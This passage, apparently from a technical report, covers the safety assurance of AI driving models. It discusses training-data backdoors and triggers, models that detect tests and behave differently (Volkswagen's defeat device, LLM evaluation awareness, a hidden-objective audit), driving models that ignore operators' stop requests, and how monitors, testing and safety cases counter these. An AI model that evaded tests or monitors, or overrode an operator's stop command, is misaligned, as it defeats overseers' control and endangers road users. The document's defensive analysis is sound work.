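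The method also works for some more complicated functions, but only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Those for driving do not seem to have one. For example, we cannot split a picture of a junction into two random pictures and add their steering angles to get the correct angle for the original.

A carmaker can get more practical protection by controlling the training. Repeating the training with its own random numbers defeats a supplier who tampered only with the original random numbers. This doesn't help if the trigger is in the training data, and training a large model twice is expensive.

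### Backdoors in driving models

Researchers have planted much simpler backdoors in driving software by adding altered examples to the training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a sign-recognition network that worked normally except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on signs from another country, so adapting a purchased network doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

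More recent work concerns models that combine images with language. *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary objects as triggers. When a pedestrian held one of these objects, the model chose to accelerate in 92% of tests. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used faint reflections in the image to make a model give much longer answers, which delayed its response.

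These experiments show that an attacker needs neither advanced cryptography nor access to the finished vehicle. A few people with access to the training data may be enough. Checking where that data came from, and who could change it, is likely to prevent more of these attacks than inspecting the finished network. The experiments used research models and recorded or simulated scenes, so they don't show how easily someone could attack a production car.

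A monitor with its own sensors should catch both the acceleration and the late answers, but not a trigger that only sends the car to the wrong place.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network reaches its output. For driving, the oldest method is a heat map marking the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a model brakes and the map highlights the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, an engineer may suspect that the model has learned to respond to lights instead of distance.

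Heat maps can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights in the later layers of networks with random ones. The networks no longer worked, but some popular kinds of heat map barely changed. Those maps mostly showed the edges of objects, which look like a sensible explanation whether or not the network used them.

With newer methods, researchers look for patterns among the network's internal values that correspond to a concept such as "brake lights on". They can then suppress the pattern and observe whether the output changes, which is better evidence of a cause than a picture. Some driving models also generate explanations in words, but these are another output of the network and may not reflect how it selected the path.

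The most relevant test of whether such methods can find a learned goal was done on a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to look for concerning behaviour. Three teams identified the goal. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

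This is encouraging and gives an assessor good reason to demand access to a driving model's weights and data. But researchers had planted the goal, and the successful teams could read both the training documents and the model's answers in plain language. A driving model that outputs waypoints offers far fewer clues. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues also applies to interpretability, since the customer in their second construction can inspect every weight and still learn nothing about the backdoor.

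Interpretability can therefore reveal a problem in a driving model, but it can't yet show that the model has none. It is most useful when it leads to an experiment. For example, an engineer who suspects the brake-light rule can erase the lights from recorded images, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model still slows down.

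## Testing the vehicle and judging a clean record

Nobody can yet prove that a full-size driving model behaves well in traffic, so makers have to test it. They begin where a crash can't hurt anyone and finish with driverless cars carrying passengers. A good result supports a claim only about conditions like those in the tests, and even that claim can be false if the software behaves differently during tests.

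### From the simulator to the street

In a simulator, the driving model receives simulated camera images and controls a simulated car. The motorway car can approach its queue thousands of times in a night, in rain or with a lorry close behind. *SPHINX* (2026) notes that engineers can also replay a difficult episode and stress-test the model on situations that road recordings don't contain. But a simulator can't reveal errors in its own assumptions. If the simulated brakes take effect after 0.2 seconds and the real ones after 0.35, every simulated stop from 30 m/s is 4.5 metres too short.

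A simulated drive without a crash may still have come close to one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that finds near misses in such drives and restarts the simulation from those moments with small changes. Many of the near misses then became failures. Engineers should therefore record how close the car came to failing, as well as whether it passed the test.

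In fault injection, engineers break part of the system on purpose and observe how the rest responds. They might connect the car's real computers to a simulator, then freeze a camera image, delay the brake messages or cut one power supply. This tests the monitor, the switchover and the backup controller, which ordinary driving hardly uses. The method covers only the faults that engineers think to inject.

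Testing on a closed track adds real tyres, brakes and sensors, with soft dummies in place of people. Here the engineers would discover the longer brake delay. But they can run far fewer tests than in a simulator, and few unexpected things happen on a track.

Testing on public roads exposes the car to situations its developers did not anticipate. At first a safety driver sits behind the wheel, but when the driver takes over, no one can see what the car would have done. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe how developers analyse these moments afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed. The answer depends partly on how other road users would have reacted, which again has to be simulated.

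The last stage, driverless service, tests the whole system, including the remote staff, with nobody in the car to take over. It also exposes the public to any failure the earlier stages missed.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Random simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful drives. Falsification instead searches for failures, using a program that keeps changing the surroundings until the vehicle violates its specification. But in city traffic such a search can always find some freak situation that ends in a crash, as the researcher Anthony Corso explains in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022). If an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, the crash reveals little about the driving software.

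Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe how it works. At each step, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movement or a sensor error, and a model of the environment supplies the probability $p$ of each choice. A run that ends in a crash scores

$$R + \sum_t \log p(x_t),$$

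where $R$ is a fixed reward and $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. A run without a crash gets no reward and loses points according to how far it was from one. The program uses reinforcement learning to raise its score over many runs, and it needs no knowledge of what is inside the software under test.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the motorway car, now in a town, can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, she steps out without looking (1 in 1,000) and the camera misses her for half a second (1 in 100), a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. In the second, she sprints from the kerb and two sensors fail at the same time, with a combined probability of 1 in 10 billion. Both runs end in a crash, but the first scores higher, so the engineers get the failure more worth fixing.

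Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. They started 100 simulated encounters from positions likely to bring two aircraft close together. The search found a near collision in 18 of them, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

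The search controlled what the pilots did before they responded to an advisory, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Most of the near collisions needed an unlikely combination of events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacts. With three aircraft, the search found a design weakness. Each aircraft could receive contradictory messages from the other two, after which the system assigned all three the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about this weakness and were working on it, but the search found it independently.

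Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching for encounters that only one of them handled badly. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS, from the same number of searches. A carmaker could use the same method before releasing an update, to look for crashes that occur only with the new version.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 m/s. The car's simple driving program ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search used this to produce collisions. Koren and colleagues knew the program was unsafe, so the result is mainly evidence about the method, not about real cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues,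 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. The search found a wider range of crashes after Corso and colleagues built knowledge about driving into it.

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. The search program uses near misses to work towards a crash, but a backdoor that responds only to one exact trigger produces no near misses, so searching for it is little better than guessing.

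### How many miles are enough

If searching can't settle the matter, it is tempting to let the cars drive until the record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. Let $F$ be the probability of a death per mile. A fleet with that rate drives $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $F$, one needs enough miles to make this probability 5%:

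$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Stronger claims need far more driving:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
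|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the fleet must also meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers it is compared with, and equally often. The record of a fleet that doesn't drive in snow can't support a claim about driving in snow. On a strict reading, the count of miles also restarts with every software update.

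Aviation has a harder target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies tested together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

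Fixing errors during testing doesn't make it practical to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli used results from an earlier experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. An aircraft system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would need 23 repairs to reach that level, and finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also includes the caveat that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

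Carmakers have two advantages over aircraft makers, though neither provides the evidence before release. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours, so one year without a dangerous failure would support a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, but customers would be the ones testing the cars. Carmakers can also simulate a million cars at once, reaching 10 billion hours in about 14 months. The result would depend on whether the simulator produced rare situations as often as real roads do, and nobody can check that for situations as rare as one in a billion.

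### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
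| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is few enough that luck could have played a part, but even if Waymo's long-run average were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

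Waymo counts all the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It compares them with a human crash rate based on police records and mileage from the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

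What the comparison includes is more open to doubt. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says that it couldn't adjust for the time of day, and that its cities have no appreciable snow. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the age of the cars by comparing insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

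The method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This matches how police records count vehicles, but if a robotaxi stopped suddenly and the two cars behind it hit each other, the crash would not be in the comparison.

Combining data from all software versions is a bigger limitation for anyone judging the next update. If an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, we would expect about 0.55 of them in its first 5 million miles, with a 58% chance of seeing none. The good record of earlier versions would hide the change for some time.

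Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is based on the average death rate for all American roads and assumes a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nothing suggests the Waymo was to blame, but the 275 million figure no longer applies because Waymo's record now includes a fatal crash.

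The record is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people on these streets than human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence on whether the software could override the people in charge, because a robotaxi that ignored a request to pull over and hit nothing would not appear in any of the figures.

### Behaviour tied to a rare condition

The mileage formula assumes that every mile is equally likely to reveal the failure. A learned goal, or a backdoor, may affect the car only in one particular situation. If that situation arises once in a billion miles, the probability of meeting it in a 100-million-mile test is

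$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^8} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

More than 90% of such tests would end without any sign of the problem. The fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles to have a 95% chance of meeting the situation at least once. After release, though, a million cars that each drove 9,000 miles a year would meet it about nine times a year.

Some conditions make even this calculation too optimistic. If the behaviour begins on a certain date, or when an attacker displays a sign, no amount of earlier driving will reveal it. All the cars might then misbehave on the same day. Test driving, however long it continues, also cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only when nobody is testing the car.

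### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Engineers have already written software for production cars that behaves differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that recognised the official emissions test, which is run in a laboratory with the driven wheels on rollers and the car following a published schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It then selected settings that kept nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, within the legal limit. On the road it used other settings, and emissions reached up to 40 times the limit.

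Researchers discovered this by testing cars on the road, not by reading the code. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team from West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The team carried portable instruments in the cars and drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

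Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update meant to fix the problem. California's regulator tested updated cars from May 2015 and found little improvement. Volkswagen later admitted in court that employees had used software updates to make cars already on the road better at detecting a test.

Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties, and American courts sent two employees to prison.

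For six years, the cars passed a test that regulators ran themselves with accurate instruments. Repeating the test on the same rollers would have given the same result. The researchers found the difference because they measured the cars in normal use, with equipment that Volkswagen didn't control.

### Whether a driving model could do the same

A trained model might learn to tell tests from real driving without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a model partly in a simulator that penalizes speeding and partly on recordings of people who speed. Simulated images look slightly different from real ones, so the model could learn to keep to the speed limit in the simulator and exceed it on the road, because that combination gets the best score in training.

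In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading language models distinguished test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people did. It is unknown whether driving models make a similar distinction, and whether it changes how they drive. Test tracks do offer them clues, such as dummies instead of pedestrians and the same few bends every day.

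### What a tester can do about it

A tester can start by removing clues that the car is being tested. Regulators can buy or rent cars as ordinary customers do, or order robotaxis under ordinary names, and compare the results with announced tests. Suppose a car fails to give way at 4 of 200 crossings when its maker knows about the test, and at 14 of 200 when the maker doesn't. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the maker should have to explain it. Testers can't stage an emergency among the public, so unannounced tests mostly cover everyday driving. The European Union made a similar change after the Volkswagen case and has required on-road emissions tests for new car models since 2017.

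The instruments should also be independent of the driving computer. If that computer writes the only log, a fault in it can corrupt both the driving and the evidence. A tester's own camera, satellite receiver and acceleration sensor are enough to measure speeds, gaps and braking. To find out who or what commanded the brakes, the tester also needs a recorder on the vehicle's network that the driving computer can't alter.

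With a good recording, engineers can replay a real drive to the driving model on a test bench. The same software with the same inputs should produce the same commands, apart from small differences in timing and rounding. A larger difference suggests that the car ran a different version of the software or that the model used an input missing from the recording. Engineers can also change one detail that should not matter, such as the date or location, and see whether the commands change. Replay works only over short periods, because once the model chooses a different path, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen.

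None of these methods can guarantee that a rare condition turns up. But testers can test the monitor without waiting for the driving model to produce a dangerous command, by replacing the model's output with dangerous commands and checking that the monitor blocks them in time. If it blocks all of 300 randomly chosen commands, the formula used for the mileage gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of commands like those. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, it must block about 30,000 in a row, which is manageable on a test bench with the real computers and a simulated road.

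The testers should include the worst commands they can devise, such as full acceleration just after a check or a fault that repeats at the interval of the monitor's filter, because random commands may never expose a weakness in timing. They should then repeat a smaller set of tests on a track to include the real brakes. The monitor must run its production software and receive no signal that a test is under way. If the connection used to inject the commands stays active in the cars that customers buy, an attacker who reaches it can send the same commands.

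## Making the safety case and getting approval

The maker of the motorway car now has an authority map, a hazard analysis, a proof, a failure-rate calculation and thousands of test results. A safety case uses these as evidence in a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that makers submit a written version to the regulator. It would describe the vehicles and how they operate, and present the safety analysis, the tests and how the maker manages safety. It would also contain the argument, which explains why this evidence is complete enough to support the claims. Without the argument, the regulator might not know which claim each test report supports.

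### A safety case for the motorway car

The top claim could be that no output of the driving model can cause a collision that the backup controller could have prevented by taking over just before that output. The maker therefore can't let the model drive at high speed to within 40 metres of the queue and then argue that no backup could have stopped the car from there.

If the stated use is driving on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s, the top claim depends on six sub-claims, all of which must be true.

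| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's commands reach the brakes, steering and motor only through the switch | Authority map; attacks on the real wiring by an outside team | A servicing message or update channel that is missing from the map |
| The monitor switches while the backup can still avoid a collision | Machine-checked proof; comparison of the code with the formula; dangerous commands injected on a test bench | Brakes that are weaker or slower than the proof assumes |
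| The monitor detects every obstacle that the proof assumes it detects | Separate lidar with a calculated minimum object height; track tests | A low object, fog, or a vehicle coming the wrong way |
| The check runs every tenth of a second on uncorrupted data | Proved kernel; calculated longest running time; fault injection | A neural-network chip that can write to the monitor's memory |
| The backup can steer and brake when the switch connects it | Its own power supply and network; a test before each trip; hardware failure rates | One cause that disables both channels |
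| The model can't weaken the backup beforehand | Monitoring of brake temperature and battery charge | Heating or wear that no sensor measures |

An assessor should probably start with the last column. For the second sub-claim, the monitor switches at 85.6 metres, which allows for brakes that slow the car at 6 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. If a track test shows a delay of 0.35 seconds, the car can hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The maker then has to raise the switching distance to about 90 metres and repeat every test that used the old figure.

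Small doubts add up. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of the six sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. Even a 1% doubt can outweigh a very low calculated failure rate. Suppose the case concludes that dangerous failures happen at the ASIL D limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a flaw and the true rate is $10^{-5}$. The expected rate is then

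$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or eleven times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so another month spent looking for the flaw would reduce the risk more than better chips would.

A worse backup makes the top claim easier to meet. If the backup could never avoid anything, the claim would be true of any car. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about what the backup can do, such as stopping in its lane from 30 m/s within 81 metres.

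Neither claim covers an operator's request to stop. The maker needs a second top-level claim, that the car stops within a stated time after such a request, whatever the driving model outputs. The evidence would include the wiring from the stop button to the backup controller, a model check of the timer that enforces the request, and a test in which the driving computer commands full acceleration while somebody presses the button. A remote supervisor's request can't arrive when the data link is down, so the claim has to state which operators it covers.

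### Which causes of harm the standards address

Makers take much of this evidence from published standards, each originally written to address a particular cause of harm. The last column of this table shows how each standard applies to a component that acts against its operators.

| Standard | Cause of harm | Does it cover a component that acts against its operators? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Only indirectly, if a monitor carries the whole requirement |
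| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without any fault, and foreseeable misuse | Only if the maker finds the situations that trigger the behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components, including errors from training data | Partly, but tests may not reveal a learned goal |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Attack | Yes if somebody tampered with the component, no if ordinary training produced the behaviour |
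| UL 4600 | Any cause, through a safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | Only if the authors of the case include it |
| DO-178C | Errors in aircraft software | It excludes unrequested functions by tracing code to requirements, which doesn't work for a neural network |
| DO-333 | The same errors, with proofs replacing some tests | It helps to prove the monitor, but not what a network has learned to pursue |
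| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Errors in aircraft components built with machine learning | Not settled, and work on reinforcement learning comes later |

ISO 26262 requires its own safety case, which covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. MISRA, a group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, explains in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) that its 2019 guidelines covered only that case and that it has since been working on highly automated vehicles. A maker could have a complete ISO 26262 case for a car that drives into an overturned lorry because its network never learned to recognise one. Nothing in the car has broken, so the maker needs ISO 21448 as well.

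None of the published standards treats a learned goal as a separate cause of harm. A manufacturer can still address this risk by assuming that the driving model could produce any output, because the safety argument then does not rely on the model behaving safely. Among aviation standards, ASTM F3269, which covers monitors and backups, comes closest to this approach.

European Union law may already cover a driving system that learns a goal its designers did not intend. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines malfunctioning behaviour to include "unintended behaviour" of a component with respect to its design intent. Acting on such a goal fits that definition, so an authority has grounds to ask about it. But the regulation also defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than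 that of comparable manual driving. A fleet that injured far fewer people than human drivers do could stay within that limit even if its cars sometimes overrode an operator's command to stop.

The EU rules also let an operator, on board or remote, deactivate the automated driving system (ADS) or request that it manoeuvre the car to a safe stop. The definition of the ADS includes all the hardware and software that drives the car, so on its own it would let a maker send the request to the driving model instead of the backup controller.

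Aviation has the strictest tradition of tracing software to written requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This record counts only cases where software departs from its specification. On the 737 MAX, the MCAS flight-control software did what its specification required and 346 people died, so anyone relying on the record also needs to know who checked the specification.

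SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why existing standards can't reliably be used for machine learning, in preparation for a new standard. That standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. A presentation by its committee in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

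*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the draft's two stages of development. Engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will fly. The second stage matters because rounding or converting the weights can change what a network does. The draft relies heavily on DO-178C and its counterpart for hardware. The committee does not plan to publish its analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning until June 2027, although this kind of training is the most likely to produce something like a goal. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed guidance that includes reinforcement learning.

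ISO/TS 5083 also gives carmakers newer guidance on designing, testing and later monitoring automated driving systems. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published. An assessor who finds it cited in a safety case should therefore ask whether the carmaker applied it or only cited it.

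### Approval under UN Regulation 185

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should then start putting some or all of the rules into national law, or tell the forum why it can't.

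Regulation 185 was not yet in force in October 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new framework to take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object, and it won't bind any country that has objected.

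The authority first audits the maker's safety management system, the procedures by which the maker finds hazards, controls changes and responds to incidents throughout the life of the vehicle. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, describes the rest of the process. The maker submits a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The authority judges the evidence from simulation, track and road tests, including whether the simulator is credible, and may demand demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them, report safety-relevant events and update its hazard analysis with what it learns.

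The regulation requires the ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It sets no crash rate or stopping distance. This standard suits the motorway car, because a fixed test would probably have used a few staged obstacles and left the monitor unexamined. But authorities have to use judgement to apply it, and a car that one authority approves can be sold in countries whose own experts might have refused it.

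Authorities may also have to start without agreed guidance. A guidance document explains how to structure a safety case and carry out confirmatory tests, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum won't vote on it before March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UK paper for the October 2026 meeting in Sydney, some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment instruction, and some instructions match no requirement. If the operator's right to stop the car were a requirement with no matching instruction, manufacturers would have to provide it, but nobody would have to check that they had.

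The UK also asked about approving an ADS separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. One audit could then cover a system that several carmakers buy. But the monitor's proof depends on the car. If a supplier proves its monitor for brakes that achieve 6 m/s² and a van maker installs it in a van that achieves only 5 m/s², the switching distance has to rise from 86 to 101 metres. The UK paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties of separate approval, and either could keep the van maker from learning that the distance must change.

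The European Commission has proposed monitoring vehicles in service with indicators that warn of a crash before it happens. It tested two on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators would help detect a car that follows too closely, but not one that fails to respond to its operators. To detect the second problem, a maker could report how often the monitor cut off the driving model and how long the car took to begin slowing after each request to stop.

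### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

Regulation 185 doesn't prescribe how the driving software works. On 3 October 2026, Japan proposed discussing whether end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, need separate requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders can't see how the model makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the working group to identify the issues and discuss possible requirements before considering rule changes. A maker applying for approval in early 2027 will therefore face no special requirements for end-to-end systems.

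A monitor makes the lack of visibility less serious, but it doesn't explain accidents. To explain one, investigators need the exact software version, the camera images, the model's commands and the monitor's decisions. The new rules already require a data recorder, but if it stores only what the car did, investigators can't tell whether the model or the monitor applied the brakes. Japan's discussion could usefully begin with what the recorder should store.

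### Self-certification in the United States

No federal agency has to approve an automated car's safety case before the car goes on sale in the United States. Makers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. By law these standards must be specific and objective, and none sets out how an ADS must drive. Some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls, and relies partly on crash reports that companies must file. In 2026 it sought to renew and streamline that reporting requirement.

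The United States supported GTR 26, but this doesn't change American law. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a docket for public comments, which is due to close a year later. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, testing methods and behaviour after a crash. NHTSA plans to release drafts chapter by chapter, but even the final version will not be binding.

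Congress could change this with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA has asked for comments on interim guidance for exempting commercially deployed automated vehicles from existing standards. Makers may need such exemptions for cars without pedals or a steering wheel.

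### Who checks the maker's argument

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluated them. A vehicle's maker writes the claims in its safety case, selects the evidence and decides which doubts to mention. The motorway car's maker, for example, could leave out the track test that found the longer brake delay, and the safety case would still look complete.

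This happened with a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the manufacturer's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

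Under the UN rules, the maker writes the safety case, and the authority audits the company, evaluates the argument and can order confirmatory tests. The maker has to write the case because nobody else knows the design well enough, and tests written by a regulator have their own weaknesses, as Volkswagen demonstrated. This is the usual reply to the criticism that makers write their own safety cases, and it is reasonable in countries that approve vehicles before sale. It doesn't answer Consumer Reports, whose complaint is about the United States, where no such review is required. The organisation asks for evaluation by NHTSA, independent experts or some other sufficient means.

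Independent review can also fail. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project's independent adviser signed off the work without having read the manufacturer's reports. A reviewer needs access to the car and its data, time to use them, and no reason to fear losing the next contract. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat all the work. If 10 of the 200 pieces of evidence in a safety case are defective, a reviewer who picks 30 at random and repeats the work behind them has about an 81% chance of finding at least one defect. The maker must not know beforehand which 30 will be picked.

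### When an update reopens the case

A safety case applies to one version of a car. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires makers to keep track of the software in each vehicle, protect updates from tampering, and check before releasing an update whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker may need an extended or new approval. An identification number links the software to its approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a newer version of the regulation makes this number mandatory for updates to vehicles already registered.

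Retraining a driving model can change every decision the car makes, even if no code is added. How much of the safety case then needs review depends on the design. The motorway car's top claim still holds after retraining, but the maker has to confirm that the new network doesn't delay the monitor's check and that the monitor takes no information from the network. Claims about how well the car drives, such as how rarely it brakes unnecessarily, need new evidence because they depend on the model.

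Changes elsewhere in the car can matter more. If new motor software raises the maximum acceleration from 3 to 5 m/s², the switching distance grows by only about a metre, but the old proof does not cover the car until the maker updates that figure. Cheaper brake pads that reduce the deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s² add 15 metres to the switching distance, even though the software and the identification number stay the same. If the maker replaces the monitor, nearly everything has to be reassessed.

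A safety case should also be reopened when events on the road contradict one of its claims, even if nothing in the car has changed. The European Commission has proposed that the rules explicitly link findings from monitoring to corrective action and a review of the approval.

### The Avride recall

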